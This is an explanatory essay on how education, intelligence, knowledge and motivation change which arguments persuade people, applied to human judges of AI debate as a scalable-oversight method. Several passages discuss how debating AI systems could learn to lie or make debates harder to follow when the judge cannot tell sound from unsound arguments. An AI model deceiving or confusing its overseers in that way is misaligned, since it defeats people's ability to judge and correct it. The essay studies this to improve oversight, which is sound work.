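# How education and intelligence change which arguments persuade people, and what follows for human judges of AI debate

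## What it means for an argument to persuade one audience and not another

Researchers who study how messages change people's beliefs have long asked whether education and intelligence make people easier or harder to convince, and of what. The question also matters in AI safety, where some researchers want people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by listening to those systems argue and deciding which one is right.

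A drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. What does the hammer cost? *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 4,407 people given this problem online, 67% answered $30 and 26% gave the right answer, $15. One argument for $15 is that if the hammer cost $30, the drill would cost $330 and the pair $360, which is too much, whereas $15 and $315 add up correctly. A reader who is comfortable with arithmetic will probably drop the $30 answer immediately. Another may lose track halfway, or follow every step and still feel that $30 must be right. Some readers will prefer the shorter argument for $30, that taking 300 from 330 leaves 30.

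The argument for $15 is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion. The argument for $30 is unsound, because the subtraction would give the hammer's price only if the drill cost exactly $300. Experiments on persuasion often classify arguments as "strong" or "weak" instead, based on test readers' ratings. Those ratings are an unreliable measure of soundness in a case like this one, where two thirds of the test readers would start out agreeing with the unsound argument.

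### The traits of an audience

Education is the easiest trait to record. Surveys record years of schooling or the highest level completed. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a study of moral attitudes, had participants choose from a list of levels from middle school to a doctorate.

Intelligence is harder to measure. It usually means a general capacity to reason, solve problems, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly, and the standard measure is an IQ test, such as Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Surveys rarely have room for a full IQ test, so they use shorter tests. *False memory and COVID-19*, a study of belief in fake news, uses Wordsum, a ten-word vocabulary test on which people average about six correct answers. Wordsum correlates well with full intelligence tests, though people also learn vocabulary at school.

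Schooling and intelligence each increase the other. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reviews a meta-analysis that estimated gains of 5.23 IQ points from starting school a year earlier, 2.06 from an extra year of basic education, and 1.20 from an extra year of higher education. The paper disputes the last figure because the studies behind it have a weaker design. The genetic analysis in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* suggests that intelligence affects years of schooling about as strongly as schooling affects intelligence. So when graduates and non-graduates react differently to an argument, the degree may not be the reason.

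Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a wrong first answer. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a test of it with three short trick problems, and the drill and hammer problem is a variant of one of them. Critics have long suspected that it is only a maths test. Meyer and colleagues, whose team included both sides of that dispute, gave the same people eight trick problems and eight ordinary maths problems. Scores on the two correlated strongly, at 0.75. But the trick problems were better at predicting who would avoid tempting errors in questions without any maths, and worse at predicting performance on plain arithmetic. The team also told people which trick problems they had missed and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. Some people evidently could do the sums but had not checked their answers. Most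 of the errors remained, though, so a low score can still reflect either a failure to check or an inability to solve the problems.

Need for cognition is how much a person likes and seeks effortful thinking, so it is a motive rather than an ability. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about enjoying hard problems. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* recounts that the psychologists Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 such statements and kept the 34 that best separated university faculty from assembly-line workers. Those two groups differ greatly in schooling, so some of the trait's correlation with education may come from the way the questionnaire was made. The link with intelligence is modest. In *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) pooled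 studies of the two traits in the title, which are closely related, and found a correlation of 0.23 with general intelligence. That amounts to about 5% of variance in common (0.23 squared), so neither intelligence nor the enjoyment of hard thinking is a good predictor of the other.

Subject knowledge is what a person knows about the matter in dispute, and a factual quiz on the topic measures it. A nurse who left school at sixteen may know more about dressing a wound than a physics professor. Experimenters can remove subject knowledge by asking about things that no participant could know. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people about science fiction stories they had not read, and in 91% of cases they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Prior belief is what a person thought about the question before hearing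 the argument. It is separate from subject knowledge because people can be sure of things they know nothing about.

### Measuring persuasion

The persuasive effect of an argument is the average change in an audience's belief, towards the argument's conclusion, that the argument causes compared with not meeting it. To measure it, a researcher takes a group of people and lets chance decide who reads the argument and who reads nothing, or something irrelevant. Everyone then answers the same question, say how likely the conclusion is on a scale from 0 to 100. In symbols:

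persuasive effect = (average belief of those who read the argument) − (average belief of those who did not)

If people who read the argument average 48 and those who don't average 40, the effect is 8 points. Assigning people at random makes the two groups alike, on average, in schooling, prior belief and everything else, so the argument explains the gap.

Some experiments instead question the same people before and after they read an argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate and chose again. This design shows which people changed their minds, which group averages can't show. It still needs a comparison group, because people sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice.

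A moderator is a trait with which an argument's persuasive effect varies. To test whether education is one, researchers estimate the effect separately for graduates and non-graduates and subtract one from the other. They randomly assign who reads the argument but not who goes to university, so a difference between the groups does not show that schooling caused it. If the sample is split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size. A small study that finds no difference is therefore often weak evidence that none exists.

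"Does education change which arguments persuade people?" can mean at least four things:

- How far does an argument move each audience? Graduates might shift by 5 points and non-graduates by 10.
- In which direction? An argument could push one audience towards its conclusion and another away from it. Shifts of +6 and −6 in equal groups average to zero, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had happened.
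- Which arguments does each audience find best? Statistics may work better on one group and a personal story on the other, even if both groups move equally far on average.
- How well does each audience discriminate? Discrimination is how much more sound arguments move an audience than unsound ones do.

An invented example shows how easily the last of these can get lost. Suppose researchers test a sound and an unsound argument on two groups and find these persuasive effects, in points:

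| | Sound argument | Unsound argument | Average effect | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Non-graduates | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 1 |

The two groups differ in discrimination, which is how much further the sound argument moves them than the unsound one. The sound argument moved graduates 12 points and the unsound one 4, a difference of 8. It moved non-graduates almost as far, 10 points, but the unsound argument moved them 9, a difference of only 1. Other measures don't show this contrast. Both groups moved towards the conclusion every time, and both responded more to the sound argument. Their average effects were 8 and 9.5 points, a gap that most experiments would be too small to detect. A researcher who used only these measures could truthfully report that education hardly matters. An experiment that used only sound arguments would also have missed the difference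 in discrimination.

### AI debate

Average effects may be what an advertiser or a health campaign cares about. Discrimination becomes the important quantity when somebody has to use an audience's verdict to find out what is true, which is the situation in AI debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. It runs as follows:

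1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

The judge's instruction is, roughly, to pick whichever system said the most useful true thing. In the paper's example, two systems debate where to go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali appeals because it is warmer, but the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration beforehand but does not need to, because each system has a reason to raise whatever damages the other's case.

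Irving and colleagues use a mathematical example to show how debate might let a judge settle questions that are far too hard to answer alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below a billion. One system gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and the opponent points to it. The first system then splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. More generally, they prove that with perfect players, a judge limited to quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems whose proposed answers such a judge could check directly. Irving and colleagues offer the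 proof as an analogy and leave open whether people can play the judge's part.

Debate with human judges depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a system that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Whether it holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation fails if the judge cannot follow it or will not accept it.

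Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues set up in its standard form. The judge hears from only one expert, who is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge may ask questions and decides when to stop. Consultancy imitates the worst case of the common practice of training chatbots on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns to sound right. It is a rather lenient baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a win for debate over consultancy may show only that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half the time. The double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is a stricter comparison. It gives the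 judge a separate one-sided case for each answer, so any lead that debate keeps should come from the debaters' rebuttals.

Suppose the invented graduates and non-graduates judge a debate, each starting undecided, at 50 points out of 100 for the true answer. One system makes the sound argument for that answer, the other makes the unsound argument against it, and the two effects add up. (This is a simplification, because real debaters respond to each other.) The average graduate ends at 50 + 12 − 4 = 58 and the average non-graduate at 50 + 10 − 9 = 51. If individual scores follow a bell curve around those averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 66% of the graduates and 52% of the non-graduates pick the true answer.

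If the non-graduates were more persuadable, with 10 points added to both effects, the sound argument would move them 20 points and the unsound one 19. They would still end at 51, and 52% of them would still choose correctly. A judge's persuadability doesn't affect the result, because it helps both debaters equally. The result depends on the judge's discrimination between the two arguments and on what the judge believed at the start. If both groups had begun at 45, leaning slightly towards the false answer, the average graduate would finish at 53, favouring the true answer, while the average non-graduate would finish at 46, still favouring the false one.

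A judge's verdicts also train the debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose scoring a procedure by the reward it gives an AI system for arguing the true answer minus the reward for arguing the false one. In their example, a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believed either system with probability 0.9 would be more persuadable, but would bring the score to zero. A system trained with that judge would have no incentive to argue for the truth, and it would learn to lie if the judge found falsehoods more persuasive. This is why *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier of the judge's strengths or weaknesses.

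Psychologists and political scientists have four main views of how ability affects persuasion, which lead to different predictions about human judges of AI debate. The first is that abler people take in more of an argument but yield to it less readily, so people of middling ability may be the easiest to persuade. The second is that people who are able and willing to think hard respond to the quality of an argument, while others go by cues such as the speaker's standing or the length of the message. A third, more pessimistic view is that abler people use their ability to defend what they already believe, so they may end up further from the truth if they start out wrong. The fourth is that the same arguments move most audiences in the same direction and by similar amounts, whatever their education.

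## The view that ability governs both understanding and acceptance

In early 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers were too optimistic about an early end to the war, and wanted to convince them that defeating Japan would take a long time. The producers of its training programmes disagreed about how to do this. Some wanted to present only the reasons for expecting a long war. Others thought that a soldier who expected a short one would spend the talk rehearsing his own reasons, and would resent hearing none of them mentioned. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists working for the War Department, tried both approaches. They described the experiment in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), and Schramm reprinted their chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960).

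The Army recorded two radio talks. In both, a commentator concluded that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided talk took fifteen minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large Japanese army that US troops had yet to meet and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided talk contained all of this plus four minutes on points such as American naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The Army randomly assigned one platoon from each of eight training companies to hear the one-sided talk, another to hear the two-sided talk and a third to hear neither. The analysis covered 625 men, who guessed the length of the war in a general survey and again about a week later, straight after the talk.

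The experimenters took the percentage of men who lengthened their guess by half a year or more and subtracted the percentage who shortened it by as much. From this difference they subtracted the corresponding difference among men who had heard no talk. On this measure the two talks did almost equally well overall. The one-sided talk worked better on men who had not finished high school (46% against 31%), while the two-sided talk worked better on high school graduates (49% against 35%). Averaged over both talks, graduates were no harder to convince than non-graduates (42% against 38.5%).

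Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, a textbook chapter, drew the lesson that a persuader needs to know an audience's schooling as well as its opinions. The figures look less like a general rule once the men's first guesses come in. A man who guessed less than two years counts here as expecting a short war:

| Net percentage moving to a longer estimate | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
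| Non-graduates expecting a short war | 44 | 51 |
| Non-graduates expecting a long war | 64 | −3 |
| Graduates expecting a short war | 30 | 44 |
| Graduates expecting a long war | 39 | 54 |

The two-sided talk did better in three of the four groups, including the non-graduates who disagreed with the commentator. The only evidence for giving less educated people one side comes from non-graduates who already expected a long war. Only about a quarter of the sample expected one and about half were non-graduates, so probably fewer than thirty of these men heard each talk. Hovland and his colleagues warned that the groups were small, but calculated that sampling error would produce a gap as large as 67 points less than once in a hundred times. That calculation probably understates how often chance would produce such a gap, because it treats the men as independent cases when the experimenters assigned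 whole platoons, whose members had trained and talked together.

Better-educated men were also more likely to notice what the talks left out. Neither talk mentioned possible help from Russia, which had announced less than a week earlier that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan. Of the men who heard the two-sided talk, 23% wrote that this was missing, against 13% of those who heard the one-sided talk, and the gap was wider among the better educated. The omission seems to have weakened the two-sided talk. Among men who expected a short war, it beat the one-sided talk by 16 points if they were not counting on much Russian help, but by only 7 points if they were.

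Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after Germany. The positive numbers in the table therefore show people moving towards a prediction that turned out to be badly wrong, though most military experts had believed it too. Graduates moved towards it about as readily as everybody else.

Later research suggests that the distinction between one-sided and two-sided messages was too coarse. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his own meta-analysis, which separates messages that refute the opposing arguments from those that merely mention them. Refuting them worked slightly better than ignoring them (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while mentioning them without refuting them worked slightly worse than ignoring them (−0.05 across 65 studies). If half of all listeners were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would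 mean that roughly 54% of those who heard the refutation were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who didn't hear it. The wartime talk fell somewhere between the two types, since the commentator argued that the war would be long despite America's advantages but did not rebut each one. The 67-point difference came from one small group, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect of such messages.

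### McGuire's model

The wartime team assumed that educated listeners bring more objections to a talk. But educated listeners presumably also follow more of it, which should make them easier to persuade. The psychologist William McGuire (1968), in *Personality and Susceptibility to Social Influence*, put these two effects into one model. To change someone's mind, an argument has to pass two steps. The person must take it in, by paying attention and understanding it, and must then accept it:

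chance of persuasion = (chance of taking the argument in) × (chance of accepting it once taken in)

Ability raises the chance of taking an argument in. It lowers the chance of accepting it, because abler people tend to know more facts that count against a claim, are quicker to find gaps in the reasoning and have more confidence in the opinion they already hold. With invented numbers for a difficult argument and an easy one, the model gives:

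| Ability | Takes in difficult argument | Accepts it if taken in | Persuaded by difficult argument | Persuaded by easy argument (95% take it in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The difficult argument persuades people of middling ability most. From low to middle ability, the chance of understanding it triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while the chance of accepting it falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the chance of persuasion, which is the product of the two, rises from 0.16 to 0.30. From middle to high ability, the chance of understanding rises only by half, to 0.9, while the chance of acceptance falls to 0.2, so the chance of persuasion drops to 0.18. In general, persuasion rises with ability as long as understanding grows by a larger factor than acceptance shrinks.

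Almost everyone understands the easy argument, so greater ability barely improves understanding but still increases resistance. Persuasion therefore falls steadily as ability rises, from 76% to 19%. Most messages in large modern survey experiments are short and plain, so under this model they should persuade less able people the most.

The difference between the two columns matters for AI debate because the true answer is sometimes harder to explain than the false one. In the drill and hammer problem, the wrong answer takes one subtraction, while the right one takes a little algebra or some checking. Suppose the sound argument on some question is the difficult one in the table, the unsound argument for the opposite answer is the easy one, and each goes to a separate audience. The sound argument would then persuade 16% of the low-ability group, and the unsound one 76%. In the high-ability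 group, the sound argument would persuade 18% and the unsound one 19%.

The low-ability group does much worse here because its members didn't follow the argument for the true answer. They accept 80% of whatever they take in, whether it is true or false. If the true argument were as easy to follow as the false one, each would persuade 76% of them, which would remove the handicap without giving the truth any advantage. In this simple version of the model, people accept sound arguments no more readily than unsound ones. In *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley had made the more useful prediction that intelligence makes people more responsive to logical arguments and less responsive to illogical or unsupported ones.

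### Looking for the curve

In *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood (1992) pooled the experiments that bear on McGuire's prediction and found that less intelligent people were easier to persuade than more intelligent ones. This finding does little to test the curve McGuire predicted, because comparing two groups can show a rise or a fall but not a peak in the middle.

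Suppose the three groups in the invented example are equal in size and a researcher splits everyone at the median. The lower half then consists of the low group and half of the middle group. The difficult argument persuades 21% of the lower half and 22% of the upper half, so the researcher would report that intelligence makes no difference, although the argument persuades nearly twice as many people in the middle group as in the low or high group.

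McGuire's model predicts greater resistance among the more intelligent if the messages were easy, or if the less intelligent participants were actually of moderate ability, as they might be in a sample of students. The simpler view that ability just makes people resist also predicts this result. The model did better with self-esteem, which McGuire expected to work in the same way. Rhodes and Wood found that people with moderate self-esteem changed their opinions most.

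The political scientist John Zaller looked for the curve outside the laboratory. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he replaced intelligence with political awareness, meaning how much a person follows and understands politics, and measured it mainly with factual questions. More aware people take in more political messages. They also resist more, but Zaller defined resistance more narrowly than McGuire had. In his account, people resist a message only if it conflicts with their political leanings and they know enough to notice. They do not resist a message from their own side in this way, so the most aware people should move furthest towards it.

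Zaller applies his model to elections to the US House of Representatives. The incumbent usually has much more money and publicity than the challenger, so most of what voters hear favours the incumbent. Among voters who identified with the challenger's party, those of middling awareness were the most likely to defect to the incumbent. Zaller argues that the least aware heard too little about the incumbent to be swayed, while the most aware heard a great deal but rejected it. The model also implies that when campaign messages reach even inattentive voters, defection should peak at a lower level of awareness.

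This evidence deserves some weight because it shows the pattern from the invented table among real voters. But nobody assigned the campaign messages at random, and awareness correlates with political interest and party loyalty, which statistical controls can only partly separate from it. The resistance Zaller describes is also a poor model of good judgement, because an aware voter who rejects a message for coming from the other party will also reject that party's sound arguments.

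### Problems with the two-step model

The model can fit almost any result if researchers decide how hard the message was after seeing the data. The invented numbers have already given a peak in the middle and a steady fall. Persuasion rises steadily with ability if the argument is so hard that only 2% of the low group, 15% of the middle group and 60% of the high group take it in. With the same chances of acceptance as before, the argument then persuades 1.6%, 7.5% and 12% of these groups. Researchers can therefore explain a finding that abler people are more persuadable by saying that the message was hard, or the reverse finding by saying that it was easy.

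To test the model fairly, researchers could write a technical and a plain version of the same argument and check on separate readers how many people at each level of ability understand each version. They could then measure persuasion at three or more levels of ability. The model would fail if the same ability group was most persuaded by both versions, even though many more people understood the plain one.

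Experiments on stating the conclusion come fairly close to this. If a speaker gives only the premises, less able listeners are more likely to miss the conclusion, so stating it should help them most. Cohen describes a 1952 experiment in which Hovland and Wallace Mandell had a speaker argue for devaluing the US currency. The speaker persuaded more than twice as many listeners when the conclusion was stated as when it was left out. In 1955 another team reported that stating conclusions changed the opinions of less intelligent listeners more than those of more intelligent ones, as the model predicts.

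According to Cohen, though, later research generally failed to confirm these findings. One group of critics found that stating the conclusion improved comprehension without increasing agreement, and suspected that earlier questionnaires had measured whether people understood the speaker rather than whether they believed him. O'Keefe later pooled 17 studies and found that explicit conclusions help, with a correlation of about 0.10, but seemed to help less educated and better educated audiences equally. That counts against the model, but not decisively, because most of the messages may have been plain enough for nearly everyone to infer the conclusion. Stating it would then do little for anybody's understanding, and the small benefit would need another explanation.

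Another problem with the first step is that how much people remember of a message is a poor predictor of whether it persuades them. In 1968, the psychologist Greenwald quoted an earlier theory which held that a person "could memorize the content" of a new opinion and keep the old one. In the communication thesis *One-Sided vs. Two-Sided Messages*, Hilyard gave listeners a multiple-choice test on what they had heard. They had learned from the messages, but their scores did not correlate with how much their attitudes had changed.

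McGuire's model allows for some of this, since people who take in an argument may still reject it, but it does not allow for a correlation of zero. If the three groups are equal in size and we measure perfectly who took the argument in, the invented numbers give a correlation between taking it in and being persuaded of about 0.46 for the difficult argument and 0.22 for the easy one. Real recall tests miss people who follow an argument, accept it and forget the details within minutes, so the true relationship may be stronger than the measured one. Some people also change their minds without having followed the argument, perhaps because they trust the speaker, and the model does not account for them. Later theorists paid more attention to what people think while they listen than to what they remember afterwards. The best-known result is the elaboration likelihood model, in which the effect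 of an argument depends on how much thought the audience gives it.

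## The view that abler audiences respond to the quality of the argument

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built this model to explain conflicting findings about persuasion. Nearly every feature of a message or its speaker had increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even expert speakers were sometimes less persuasive than non-experts. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), they trace many of these conflicts to differences in "elaboration", their word for the careful thought people give to the arguments, including checking them against what they already know.

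Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a message from the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out her own tax bill under the new system. Another supports the reform because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he rejects every tax rise. Petty and Cacioppo say people take the central route to persuasion when they weigh the arguments, and the peripheral route when they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's standing. They treat the two routes as the ends of a scale, with most people somewhere in between.

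How closely a person examines an argument depends on motivation and ability. People think harder about proposals that affect them, and people with a high need for cognition think harder in general. Ability includes knowing the subject, and it drops when the message is hard to understand or something distracts the listener. Someone who badly wants the right answer but cannot follow the arguments may have nothing better to go on than the speaker's credentials.

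A simple formula, which is not in their book, shows what this means for persuasion. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a listener gives to the arguments rather than the cues:

persuasive effect = w × (pull of the argument) + (1 − w) × (pull of the cues)

Suppose a strong argument has a pull of 12 points, a weak one 2, and impressive credentials 8. A careful listener, who gives the argument a weight of w = 0.8 and the credentials the remaining 0.2, moves 11.2 points after the strong argument and 3.2 after the weak one, a gap of 8. A careless listener with w = 0.2 moves 8.8 and 6.8, a gap of only 2. If strong arguments are sound and weak ones unsound, these gaps measure how well each listener discriminates between sound and unsound arguments. In the simple version of McGuire's model, by contrast, abler people are less willing to accept whatever they understand, sound or not.

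Like McGuire's model, this one has the weakness that it can explain many different results after the fact. For example, credentials may work as a cue, count as evidence or prompt the audience to think harder, and each role leads to a different prediction. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that a person's initial opinion may bias hard thinking. The more pessimistic view, that ability mostly helps people defend their beliefs, builds on this possibility.

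### Strong arguments, weak arguments and cues

In *Effects of Need for Cognition on Message Evaluation, Recall, and Persuasion* (1983), Cacioppo, Petty and Morris gave students either strong or weak arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam. According to Macmillan's textbook page *Need for Cognition*, students high in need for cognition liked the proposal better after strong arguments than after weak ones, and argument quality made less difference to students low in need for cognition.

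This might mean that the low scorers couldn't tell the arguments apart, or that they didn't bother to. The encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition* supports the second explanation, since it says that people low in the trait can match the thinking of people high in it when the situation demands it. A judge who dislikes hard thinking might therefore still do well when the task requires it.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), an earlier experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, varied motivation directly. The researchers told some students that the exam might start the following year, and others that it would be ten years away. The strong message offered evidence, for example that exams had improved results elsewhere. The weak one relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken one and now had a prestigious job. The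 researchers also varied whether the message came from an expert commission or a high school class. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who might have to sit the exam, while the source had more effect on the others. Because the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, differences in how much people enjoy thinking cannot explain the result.

Christopher Carpenter (2015) pooled the experiments of this type in *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions*. On average, argument quality mattered more to people who were thinking carefully, as the model predicts, so the early results are unlikely to be flukes. But most of the experiments select their strong and weak arguments in much the same way, and pooling them cannot correct any flaw in that method.

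Knowledge is closer to ability than need for cognition is. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list what they believed about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it, and measured their knowledge by the number of items. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. The strong version cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal* for claims such as that regulation hurts jobs and growth. The weak version included the argument that a nuclear war would leave no future generations to enjoy the environment. Each version had a short form and a long form, which used about twice as many words for essentially the same content.

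The students rated their support for preservation on a 15-point scale, on which higher numbers meant less support and so more agreement with the interview. They averaged 2.2 before reading it. Averaging the group means that Wood and her colleagues published gives these scores afterwards:

| Knowledge of the topic | Strong message | Weak message | Long message | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
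| Low | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Middle | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| High | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The most knowledgeable students responded to the quality of the argument and hardly at all to its length. The least knowledgeable agreed more with the longer message. They also agreed more with the weak message than with the strong one, though that difference could easily be due to chance. All three groups agreed about equally with the strong message. They differed almost entirely in their response to the weak message, which moved the least knowledgeable students a lot and the most knowledgeable very little. On these figures, knowledge made students much more resistant to bad arguments but hardly more accepting of good ones.

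The experiment had only 39 to 41 students at each level of knowledge, so the statistical evidence is weak. The overall test of whether knowledge changed the effect of argument quality just missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.07), although the test for a steady trend across the three groups passed it (p < 0.05). The same tests for length gave even weaker results. The measure of knowledge also overlapped with motivation, since in a preliminary study it correlated at 0.51 with how involved people felt in the issue. It does not seem to have simply measured general cleverness, because how much students could list about a different topic did not predict their response to this one.

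Students with little knowledge noticed the difference in quality, but it didn't affect their opinions. They rated the strong message at about 10.5 out of 15 for validity and the weak one at about 6.4, nearly as large a gap as the most knowledgeable students reported. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students picked up surface signs of quality, such as a named newspaper, and had little confidence in their judgement. Another possible explanation is that people with few opinions on a topic rate arguments and form beliefs in separate steps. Either way, a judge may favour one side when asked which argument was better and the other when asked which conclusion is true.

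People can also rely on cues when the material is too hard for almost everyone. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a videotaped civil trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of the testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content.

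The experiment shows that jurors turned to credentials, but not that they reached worse verdicts, because the researchers did not compare sound testimony with unsound testimony. Trusting the better-qualified scientist is often sensible. In an AI debate between two copies of the same system, though, the debaters have the same credentials, so a judge who can't follow the arguments would have to rely on something else, perhaps length or confidence. Irving and colleagues' proposal limits the number and length of statements, which removes some of the advantage that the longer message had with Wood's less knowledgeable readers but does not make difficult material easier to understand.

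### Who decides which arguments are strong

Petty and Cacioppo usually prepare a message by writing many arguments, having test readers judge them, and keeping the ones that get clearly good or clearly bad reactions. A message counts as strong if it mainly produces favourable thoughts in people told to think about it, and weak if it mainly produces unfavourable ones. Both the test readers and the people in the main experiment are usually students.

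This makes the central finding less impressive. If students like an argument after thinking about it, other students who think about it will probably like it too, and students who pay little attention will react less. The same result would appear if the test readers shared a liking for bad arguments, such as the one for a $30 hammer. The experimenter would then conclude that people who recognized the flaws in those arguments were insensitive to quality.

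Test readers may also be judging something other than reasoning. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that earlier studies mixed up an argument's strength with its valence, which is how good or bad the claimed consequence would be. "The exam will raise your starting salary" and "the exam will please your lecturers" could have equally good evidence behind them, but most students would prefer the first consequence. Thinking harder would make them notice the salary, which would widen the gap in persuasiveness between the two messages even if the students judged evidence no better. This matters less for a purely factual question, such as whether a chemical causes a disease, where the conclusion's appeal ought to be irrelevant.

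Researchers can judge arguments without asking whether an audience likes them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) applies one method for doing this to Petty and Cacioppo's messages, sorting arguments into types and attaching critical questions to each. For arguments that reason from an effect to its probable cause, one question is whether there is any reason to doubt that the effect occurred. Such questions can show whether an argument is weak because its premise is doubtful or because it has little to do with the claim it is supposed to support.

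O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* examines whether arguments that meet general standards of good conduct also persuade. It reports that naming the sources of one's information helps slightly (a correlation of 0.07 across 13 studies), as does stating the premises and supporting information explicitly (0.14 across 18 studies, or roughly 57% of an audience persuaded instead of 43%). These results are encouraging because both practices make an argument easier to check. However, they do not show that truth persuades, since a false argument can also have explicit premises and named sources, and the studies mostly used sources that sounded reputable.

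O'Keefe also points out that a persuader with poor arguments has good reason to discourage scrutiny. If the model is right, a debater defending a false answer would do better with a tired or confused judge, and could gain by making the debate harder to follow.

Defenders of the model have a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity. They use strong and weak messages to detect whether people are thinking about the arguments, so the messages only have to produce different reactions in people who do. The theory could still have failed, because the difference in reactions might have been just as large among people with little motivation to think. The weak messages are also often weak by ordinary standards, since a friend's successful career is poor evidence for a national exam policy.

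This reply saves the psychological theory, but leaves open whether careful thinkers tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Testing that requires a standard set by someone other than the audience. In *Reasoning Independently of Prior Belief and Individual Differences in Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (1997), Keith Stanovich and Richard West had students rate arguments on social issues and compared their ratings with those of a panel made up mostly of academic philosophers. Students scored well if their ratings followed the quality of the arguments, whatever they thought of the conclusions. In two later samples of American students, scores on this kind of task correlated at 0.36 and 0.37 with results on the SAT, the college admissions test. Abler students therefore tended to agree more with the experts about argument quality, though ability accounted for only about 13% of the variation in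 scores.

These students were rating arguments, and Wood's experiment shows that this is not the same as being persuaded by them. Most of the experiments also differ from a debate. In a typical test of the model, the strong and weak messages argue for the same conclusion and each participant hears only one of them, whereas a debate judge hears arguments for opposite conclusions, and the false conclusion may be the better argued.

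### Whose agreement counts

Philosophers have their own version of the question about test readers. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish a particular audience from a universal one. A particular audience is a group such as the members of a union or a church, and a speaker can win it over with premises that only its members hold. The universal audience consists of all reasonable people, and a speaker who addresses it claims that the argument deserves everyone's agreement.

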